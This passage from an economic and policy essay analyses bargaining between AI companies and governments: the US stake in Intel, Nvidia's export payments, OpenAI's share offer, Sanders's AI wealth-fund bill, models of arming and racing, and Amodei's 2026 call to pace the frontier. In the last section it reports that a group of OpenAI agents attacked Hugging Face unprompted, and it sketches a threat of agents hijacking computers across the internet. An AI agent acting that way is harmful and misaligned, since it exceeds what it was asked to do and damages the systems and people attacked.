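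| OpenAI's proposal | 5% of shares | Undecided | No deal announced |
| Trump administration's talks | Undecided | Undecided | No deal announced |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of shares | An independent commission casts the votes | Introduced in June 2026 |

### The Intel stake

Intel does not train frontier models, but its deal shows how the administration acquires shares. On 7 August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The two met at the White House on 11 August, and on 22 August Intel's board approved the deal.

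Intel sold the government 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. The government paid with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel: $5.7 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its business making chips for other companies. In return, the government dropped the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion Intel had received earlier.

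Court documents suggest that a threat produced Intel's deal with the US government. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes record that it found the economic terms unattractive as they stood. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. Both accounts may be true, since a company can negotiate better terms for a deal it would rather not make.

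The cost to Intel's shareholders depends on what would have happened without the deal. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion. If the government would otherwise have withheld all $8.9 billion, shareholders gave up about $2 billion. If Intel was certain to receive the money anyway, they gave up the full $11 billion. If Intel had an even chance of receiving it, the cost was about $6.5 billion, and to justify the deal the board would have needed to think that the looser terms and the administration's goodwill were worth at least that much.

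Intel had some reason to think its legal position was good. In December 2024 its finance chief had called the grant agreement "ironclad", according to an Intel shareholder's lawsuit, *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026). But Intel couldn't easily wait for a court to enforce the agreement, because it had lost $16.6 billion in a single quarter of 2024 and had to meet construction milestones to collect the rest of the money.

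The threat against Tan also shows that an executive's fallback can differ from the company's. Tan stood to lose his job, while the government's shares came from all of Intel's shareholders. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) reports that Trump later said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job". The government agreed to vote with the board on most matters, which Paisner argues benefited the directors but not other shareholders. If so, the deal gave the directors more control as well as giving the public money.

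Paisner also argues that no law allows the government to acquire Intel's shares and wants the court to cancel them. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, agrees that the legal basis is doubtful. Congress has given only a few agencies the power to buy shares, and earlier administrations used laws such as the CHIPS Act for grants and loans. The case moved to a federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), and a judge was due to hear it on 10 December. A shareholder may therefore be able to undo a deal even after the company has given in to a threat.

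The government has made a large paper profit on its stake in Intel. The stake was worth about $36 billion in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), and Trump put it at $60 billion in June. It lost value when Intel's shares later fell by nearly 29% in one day, according to CNA's *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (2026). The gains don't prove that Intel's other shareholders benefited from the deal, because other chip companies' shares also rose. The more Intel is worth, the more its other shareholders gave away, so they gained only if the government's support caused enough of the rise to more than make up for what they gave away.

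### Nvidia's payments for sales to China

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales there. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for 25%.

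The government created the pressure to agree, because Nvidia would have lost the sales without a licence. But Nvidia had its own reason to agree, since it wanted to sell in China and had lobbied for permission. If it keeps 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, paying the government 15% of revenue takes a quarter of that profit and leaves Nvidia far better off than with no sales.

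When the US government licenses chip sales to China in return for a flat percentage of the revenue, it trades control for money. The payment does not reduce any danger the chips pose in Chinese hands, and the government has little reason to require a licence for harmless chips. A government might reasonably accept a small security risk for enough money, but it should then charge according to the risk, which a flat percentage of revenue doesn't do.

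The payments also faced two legal objections. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. In late August 2025 Nvidia said the government had not yet written the 15% share into a regulation. In January 2026 the government adopted a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States before going abroad. Because the tariff is formally a tax on imports, it avoids the constitutional ban more easily.

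A share of revenue is worth little if the buyer's government can stop the sale. The Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and sales in the autumn of 2025 were insignificant.

### OpenAI's offer and the administration's talks

Sam Altman suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government should own shares in AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In early June 2026, NOTUS reported preliminary talks about companies giving up shares voluntarily, perhaps to fund a dividend for every household. Anthropic was not taking part. On 5 June, Trump told reporters he would soon meet "all" the companies about the idea, but according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*, the companies learned of the meeting from his remarks.

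On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes an estimate that the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

Techdirt treats the proposal as an attempt to appease Trump. The timing partly supports this view, because OpenAI was then waiting for the administration to approve a wide launch of GPT-5.6. But Altman had raised the general idea more than a year earlier, so it didn't come from the disputes of 2026, though they may explain why OpenAI proposed a specific figure in July.

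Public anger was probably at least as important. NOTUS cites a poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and local opposition was delaying data centres. OpenAI could see giving up 5% as insurance against losing much more. The gift would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing half the company ($426 billion at the March valuation) by more than ten percentage points, though that is a large reduction to expect from one gift.

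If OpenAI's gift calmed voters, other AI companies would benefit without giving up anything. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that OpenAI wants them to hand over similar stakes, perhaps for this reason. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

A deal would also face legal problems. The government got its Intel shares by converting CHIPS Act grants, but it has no similar grants to convert at OpenAI, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios. OpenAI's other shareholders might also sue over a gift of this size, as Paisner did over Intel. But a company that depends on officials for permits and model releases may find it hard to withdraw an offer it made voluntarily if the president insists on the deal.

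### Sanders's tax payable in stock

On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would require large AI companies to hand over half of their shares as a one-time tax. According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to pay. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would have to separate those businesses from their AI business.

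The shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% of its value each year. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says this could provide more than $1,000 for every American. The annual payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American, so payments of that size would leave nothing for the health care and housing that the bill also mentions. Fast-growing companies also rarely pay large dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares, which would gradually reduce its voting power.

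Control matters more in this bill than in the other proposals. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions it thought harmful. The president would choose the members from names provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own shares but could not support 50%. Sanders wanted that figure because it would give the public decision-making power, so the two were probably further apart on control than on money.

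The bill doesn't depend on threatening companies into signing an agreement. Because Congress would pass it, it also avoids the question of authority that surrounds the Intel stake. It would still face a constitutional challenge. The Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes, such as property taxes, among the states by population. The bill calls its levy an excise tax, probably to avoid that rule, but a court might see it as a tax on owning shares or as a taking that requires compensation.

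The threshold would lead many companies to keep their AI revenue just below it, because a company with $199 million in AI revenue could lose half its shares by selling another $1 million of services. The penalty for not handing over the shares looks weak. Leddy puts it at $1 million on top of the shares owed in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

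Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its legal seat if it kept its American management or most of its shareholders. A frontier company would also struggle to take its chips and finance with it (see the section on relocation). Smaller companies could move more easily, and founders could start new ones elsewhere.

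According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill may still affect bargaining by making smaller demands look moderate. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants the government to take half of the companies' shares, so the companies' fear of losing those shares doesn't depend only on Democrats winning elections.

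### Would a government with shares regulate less strictly?

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the government might avoid imposing or enforcing safety rules that would reduce the value of its investment. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, objects more broadly that the government can't stay neutral if it owns part of the AI companies it also buys from, taxes and can prosecute.

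A small stake in an AI company would only modestly increase the government's incentive to protect the company's profits, because the government already gets 21 cents in tax from each dollar of taxable profit. Owning 5% of the company would raise its share to about 25 cents. Owning half would raise it to about 60 cents, giving the government a much stronger incentive.

The worse problem is favouritism, since the government may hold stakes in only some companies, whereas a tax applies to all of them. If OpenAI alone gave the government shares, the government would own part of Anthropic's main competitor while deciding when Anthropic could release a model. Equal stakes in all the frontier companies would remove that bias, but officials would then have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers.

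Supporters can reply that ownership gives the government and the companies a common interest. Trump described the idea as almost a "partnership with the American public". A government that shares a company's losses has more reason to think carefully before imposing a penalty. If a shutdown costs a company $20 billion, a government with a 5% stake loses $1 billion through its shares, and one with a 50% stake loses $10 billion. But the prospect of such losses also discourages justified penalties.

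Shared ownership also gives the government an interest in the company's profits, which is different from an interest in the public's safety. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the patients would bear most of the harm and the share price might hardly move. A government that cared only about its investment would give that risk too little weight, just as private owners might.

Evidence from other industries supports the objection. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found in 2016 that publicly owned facilities broke US clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones and were less likely to be penalized. Governments owned most of those facilities outright, so they are only loosely comparable to a company in which the government holds a 5% stake. With Intel, the early signs are that the government is promoting the company more than regulating it leniently. In June Trump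 announced that Intel was working with Apple to make chips and pointed to the value of the government's stake, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*.

Rules can reduce the conflict. Taylor-Kale thinks government stakes can help secure supplies needed for defence, but wants Congress to define when the government may take stakes and to outlaw conflicts of interest. Sanders's commission would separate the public's votes from the regulators, and might well be stricter than the regulators are. Even so, its payments would create a new pressure against safety rules. If a rule reduced the companies' value by a tenth, voters would notice a $1,000 payment falling by $100.

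The objection seems strongest for a stake in a single company when a president has wide discretion over model releases, which is close to what OpenAI proposed. It is weaker for a fund that holds equal stakes and follows published rules.

### Competition, taxes and elections

Competition can move far more money than any of the threats described here. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a price war lowers prices by a fifth while people use AI as much as before.

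| Who gains ($ billion a year) | Before the price war | After the price war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American users | 200 | 227 |
| Users in other countries | 100 | 113 |
| US corporate tax | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Owners | 39.5 | 7.9 |

Users gain $40 billion a year, while a 5% government stake would have brought in about $2 billion before the price war and much less after it. A government that wants the public to benefit from AI may therefore do better by keeping the market competitive than by taking shares. The two policies can also conflict, because a government that owns shares loses money when AI prices fall.

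Ordinary taxes are another way to share the gains, and they don't require a company's consent. Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 25% would give the government about the same share of future profits as a 5% stake. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded to OpenAI's proposal with "JUST. TAX. THEM," according to Axios. Other suggestions include a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, though users would pay part of it through higher prices.

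Owning shares in an AI company can bring the government money sooner than taxing the company's profits. US law lets companies deduct much of their spending on equipment and research immediately, so a fast-growing company may owe little tax for years. Its shares can rise in value during that time, and the government can sell some of them without waiting for the company to report a profit.

Voters may decide how much of the gains the public gets, because they choose the politicians who write tax law. Trump and Sanders both responded to public concern about AI in June 2026, although they disagreed about how large the public's share should be and whether it should be voluntary. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. A sum like that appeals to any politician who wants to fund something without raising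 other taxes.

### Countries without frontier companies

Sanders argues that the public deserves half of the companies because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. But his fund would pay only Americans, even though the models were also trained on books and websites written in other countries. Foreign shareholders would also lose half of their shares.

A country without a frontier company gains from AI mostly as a user. It can charge sales tax on AI subscriptions and tax local firms that become more profitable by using AI. It usually can't tax much of a foreign AI company's profit, because international tax rules assign most of that to the countries where the company has its staff and property.

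Some countries have tried to collect more from large digital companies by taxing their local revenue, and the US government has opposed these taxes. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Trade with the United States was worth far more to Canada than the tax, so Canada's fallback was weak even though its legal right to tax was not in doubt. A country that also depended on American AI models would have even more to lose in a similar dispute.

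Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can improve the fallback of a country like this. No foreign government can switch off a copy that is already running on local computers. The country would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain the system. The model might also be less capable than the best closed ones, though the difference may not matter much for many public services.

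These countries can also buy shares in AI companies listed on a stock exchange. A pension fund in Norway or Singapore can buy Anthropic's shares and benefit if they rise. But it has to pay the market price, whereas the US government got its Intel stake at a discount, using money it had already promised to Intel.

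## Whether fallbacks push companies to build capabilities faster

Bargaining over the gains from AI may also change how quickly companies produce them. One worry is that companies race partly to gain leverage over governments. The argument has four steps:

1. A company with a better fallback gets better terms from governments.
2. A lead in capability improves a company's fallback.
3. Companies know this.
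4. So they build more capable models sooner than they otherwise would.

In theory, a better fallback wins a company better terms if it helps the company during a dispute, not only afterwards. The rest of the argument is weaker, and bargaining can also make companies invest less.

### Too little investment, or too much

In the first section's example, the company and the ministry have fallbacks of 20 and 30, and a deal is worth 100. Before the talks begin, the company can spend 6 on one of three projects. Once the money is spent, the cost doesn't affect the split, which still follows (V + f − g)/2.

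| Project (cost 6) | Change in V | Change in f | Company's gain after the cost | Ministry's gain | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train the model for the ministry's tax work | +10 | 0 | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Build a spare data centre for use in a dispute | +2 | +14 | +2 | −6 | −4 |
| Improve the model for private customers | +10 | +10 | +4 | 0 | +4 |

The tax project costs the company 6 and adds 10 to the value of the deal, but the company's share rises by only 5, so the company would lose 1 and won't go ahead. This is hold-up, the same problem that faces a company with a finished data centre. The two sides could avoid it by sharing the cost in advance. If the ministry paid 3, each would gain 2. But it's hard to write a contract for a model that nobody has built yet.

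The spare data centre has the opposite problem, because the company builds it even though the two sides together lose 4. The data centre would keep private customers online if the ministry cut off the main site, so it raises the company's fallback by 14. It adds only 2 to the value of a deal, but the company builds it because its own share rises by 8.

Private customers would pay an extra 10 for a better model whether or not the ministry signs, so the deal's value and the company's fallback both rise by 10, and the company keeps the full 10. In this case, bargaining with the ministry doesn't affect the company's decision to invest.

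Most work on frontier models probably resembles the project for private customers, because companies sell the same general-purpose model to everyone. The over-investment example fits spending on protection, such as spare computing capacity, better than spending on capability. To have the same effect, a more capable model would have to be far more useful to the company during a dispute than under an agreement, and it's hard to think of a capability like that.

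The waste also depends on whether the company can use the spare data centre while the dispute continues. If it could use the site only by abandoning the talks, the site would be an outside option worth 34, and the company would still prefer to settle for about half of 102. The project would then cost the company 6 and earn it 1.

### A model of spending on threats

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies this kind of waste in general. In its model, two parties each hold some secure land and claim the same piece of disputed land. Each has a fixed amount of labour, which it can use to produce goods ("butter") or to arm itself ("guns"). More guns give a party a better chance of winning a fight for the disputed land, with diminishing returns. The parties can't make an enforceable agreement to limit guns, and they can't turn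 guns back into labour.

Once both have armed, they can fight or divide the land by a rule they knew in advance. Extra land is worth less to a party that already has a lot, so both prefer a division to a gamble on winning everything. The model compares three rules:

- *Split the surplus* gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting.
- *Equal sacrifice* makes both give up the same amount compared with their best possible deal, in which the other side gets only just enough to avoid a fight.
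- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule gives both the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

Identical parties buy the most guns when they split the surplus and the fewest when they use equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land under any of the rules, so the extra guns are wasted and both parties are best off under equal sacrifice. Splitting the surplus encourages more guns because a party that buys another one strengthens its own claim, while the lost output shrinks the surplus for both. Under equal sacrifice, the gun helps its buyer only indirectly, by lowering the best deal the other side could get, and it also lowers the buyer's own best deal.

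Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real benefits even if everyone continues to arm. A diplomat who calls threats unacceptable may be a hypocrite, but if such statements lead negotiators to give threats less weight, both sides have less reason to invest in them. Likewise, in the example above, if the company and the ministry always split the value of a deal equally, whatever their fallbacks, the spare data centre would earn the company only 1, so the company would not build it. But the norm would not solve the hold-up problem, because the tax project would still earn only 5.

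The three rules can't be ranked when the parties can trade everything for money at a constant rate, as in the formula used here, because they all give the same split. With a deal worth 100 and fallbacks of 20 and 30, that split is 45–55. The choice of rule should therefore matter most in disputes that money can't settle, such as the one over Anthropic's two restrictions on military use.

Several of the land model's other assumptions fit AI badly. Guns produce nothing, whereas a more capable AI model can find software flaws or help design drugs, so a norm that reduced investment in capability could also reduce its benefits. If the AI model is dangerous enough, building less of it may be a benefit too, but the land model can't show whether it would be. The two sides are also very different, since a company spends billions of dollars on an AI model, while a government can sometimes prepare a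 threat by drafting a letter. In simulations by Anbarci and colleagues, large differences between the parties could leave no rule that was best for both. The land model also has only two parties, so it leaves out competition between AI companies.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to the model, and that trade stops if the parties fight. In a war, each side would spend a quarter of their combined resources on arms, wasting half of the total. When the gains from trade are large, the split-the-surplus and equal-sacrifice rules can support peace without arming, though Nash's rule still leads to some arming. Companies and governments gain a lot from dealing with each other, which suggests that they waste less on threats than the model without trade implies. This version again assumes two similar countries.

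### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's experience with Mythos is the best evidence that a lead in capability helps a company bargain with governments. Within weeks of the Pentagon's designation, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, and European institutions were asking for access.

But such leads are short. OpenAI was offering a similar model by May. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. The true gap may have been larger, because benchmarks can understate differences once the best models approach full marks. But a government can gain a usable substitute even if some gap remains.

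A government that expects a substitute soon loses little by waiting. Suppose a ministry would get nothing during an impasse, but a substitute worth 60 is due in about six months on average. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the formula for mixed cases in the first section gives an effective fallback of 57, so the company's lead has reduced the ministry's fallback by only 3. A lead is worth more in cybersecurity, where six months without a model can do lasting damage.

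Visible capability can also make a company's fallback worse. The June export order and the voluntary review targeted only the most capable models, so a company with weaker ones faces less state control.

The possibility of seizure has a similar effect. Suppose a new model would add $50 billion to a company worth $1.3 trillion, and that a seizure would again cost the owners 40% of the company's value. If releasing the model raised the chance of seizure by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $5.4 billion, about a tenth of what the model adds. If it raised the chance by ten points, the expected loss would be $54 billion, and the owners would be better off not releasing it.

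A company that fears state control might hide a model instead of slowing development. It could keep using the model internally, including to build the next one, while officials and the public learned less about it. Fear of state control may therefore delay releases more than it delays development.

A risk of seizure that stays the same whatever the company builds should have little effect on investment. A 1% chance of losing 40% of a project's return lowers the expected return by 0.4%, which would stop only projects that were barely worth doing. If the government promptly paid full compensation, the risk would stop no projects. Anthropic's record listing suggests investors were not very worried.

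### Rivalry with China as a bargaining argument

Companies can try to win lighter rules without improving their own fallback, by persuading the government that strict rules would leave it worse off. Abiri argues that companies and officials use competition with China in this way. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could.

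There is good evidence that companies talked this way, but it's less clear that they changed anyone's mind. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. OpenAI and Google sent their submissions two months later, so they were telling the administration something it already believed. The submissions may still have influenced the details of July's AI Action Plan.

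Anthropic has mostly cited the rivalry with China to ask for stricter rules on chips. In a statement on American AI leadership, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the argument that state AI laws could hand China the lead, and defended SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. An Anthropic essay on the state of the race in 2028 also argues for protecting the American lead in computing power.

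This position also suits Anthropic commercially, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and most of the cost falls on chip makers. But Anthropic has also borne some costs. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies are based. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had done so.

By September 2026, the companies and the government had partly switched positions on regulation. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, while Trump used the rivalry with China to reject new rules. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to Garekar. Invoking that rivalry is also risky for a company, because officials who believe that AI will decide it have more reason to take control of the technology.

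### Spending, release dates and commercial rivalry

If companies were building faster to gain leverage over governments, they would probably have sped up after the threats of 2026. Anthropic, which received most of the threats, would probably have sped up more than its competitors and spent on things that are especially useful in a dispute.

Spending rose sharply. In October, Fortune put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Together that is as much as $740 billion. Tom's Hardware put the 2025 total at about $410 billion. But these companies were not the main targets of the threats, and data centres take a long time to plan, so much of the 2026 spending must follow from earlier decisions. The increase is more than 3,000 times the annual value of the Pentagon agreement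 that Anthropic put at risk. Demand from private customers can explain spending on this scale much more easily than bargaining with governments can.

Release dates don't support the argument either. Mythos came too soon after the designation to have been a response, and Anthropic then held it back from general release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, in the week after it filed a draft for a stock-market listing, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The planned share sale gave it a commercial reason to show its best product. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models, although OpenAI had faced only a request to limit one launch. There is no clear sign of a difference between the two companies, though a larger study of release dates might find one.

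Anthropic's largest known computing deal of the period, with Nscale, did little to strengthen its bargaining position with Washington, because the capacity is in the United States. Its new privacy policy, which lets it identify foreign users, would help it more in another export dispute. The policy change cost very little and did not require a more capable model.

Commercial rivalry is a simpler explanation for the speed. In the previous section's example, a ministry could get 70 from a competitor, so the company kept 30. If the company spends 6 on an improvement that adds 10 to the deal, it keeps all 10, because the competitor's best offer hasn't changed. If only the competitor makes that improvement, the company's share drops to 20. The improvement therefore adds 10 to the company's share whether or not the competitor invests, twice what it would add if the company were the only supplier.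 If both invest, the ministry gains 10 and the companies spend 12 in total without either earning more from the deal. Private customers create the same incentive, and there are many more of them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how rivalry can keep a race going even when it is dangerous for everyone. Suppose deploying a system carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each rival loses 1,000, and the first to deploy wins a prize of 50. A company that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces an expected loss of 100 if it waits and 50 if it goes first. If the disaster were ten times worse, these losses would be 1,000 and 950. Going first would still be better by 50, so the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

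Tan's model produces the race without any government or bargaining, but it depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the company that comes second gets almost nothing, whereas real AI companies often follow each other within months and still make sales. It also assumes that waiting does not reduce the danger. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two rivals decide whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can be stable if the feared disaster is bad enough compared with the advantage of going first.

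People inside the companies also point to competition. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Companies would be unlikely to admit that they were racing to gain leverage over governments, so their silence about that motive is only weak evidence that they lack it. But if competition already makes a project worthwhile, a slightly better bargaining position against governments won't change the decision. Bargaining probably affects how fast capabilities grow less than it affects whom companies sell to, where they build and when they release.

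### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

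By "pacing" he did not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
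- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including on how to verify it.

Anthropic's immediate commitment was to accept evaluators, a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. This is plausible in bargaining terms, because a company's position depends mostly on how its models compare with its rivals', which need not change if they all slow down together. The evaluators could also address a problem in the guns model, where the parties can't make enforceable agreements to limit arming. If outsiders can check how fast a company is building capabilities, its rivals have less reason to fear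 that it is cheating.

The other companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. These responses are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies value speed for the leverage it gives them over governments, but they are consistent with companies wanting to slow down and fearing to do so alone. However, endorsing a slowdown requires little of a company, and none had yet given up a sale.

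Trump called the concerns a hoax and said a slowdown would help China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option. Trump's objection about China has some force if only American companies slow down, since a year's pause would erase a lead of a few months. It is weaker against an agreement that China joins, though Amodei himself acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be difficult.

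David Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning seeking rules that protect established companies from newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* had earlier made a similar complaint, that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford mandatory independent testing. The worry is reasonable because testing costs about as much for a small company as for a large one, though an exemption for small developers like the one in SB 53 would address much of it. Trump made nearly the opposite objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders, and the same rules are unlikely to both protect and bankrupt them.

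Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is his strongest point, because Anthropic could delay its next release without anyone's permission. But if its rivals kept going, it would lose customers while most of the danger remained, which is the problem in Tan's model.

He added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they could face huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. If so, that is also a reason to expect liability to slow them down. In Tan's model, the incentive to race disappears if the company that deploys has to pay enough for a disaster, or if the winner shares enough of the prize with the loser. The payment for a disaster has to be about twice the harm that each of the two rivals would suffer. No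 company could afford that after a true catastrophe, so liability would work better for smaller disasters.

Another objection came from Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that the AI Act's systemic-risk duties have covered much of this since August 2025, and that Amodei never mentioned them. Constantin is right about the overlap, but those duties don't limit how fast a company may advance, and they don't allow competitors to agree on a pace.

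The government's reaction complicates the acceleration argument, because a company doesn't need leverage to get Washington's permission to move quickly. In June, Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the export order took his own models offline. In September he asked Trump, who wanted to go faster, for help slowing down. Trump rejected the request but also asserted broad criminal and regulatory powers over the companies, as MercoPress' *Trump rejects calls to regulate AI and targets Anthropic's CEO* (2026) reports. Trump had dinner with Amodei on 27 September, hours after saying of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win'", according to *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026).

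The companies needed Washington to protect them from antitrust law. Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between competitors or at least permit them, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Both statements appear in a lawsuit that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They will have to show that the executives reached an agreement and did not merely praise the same essay. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which Sacks recommended but which the employees said in their July statement that competition discourages.
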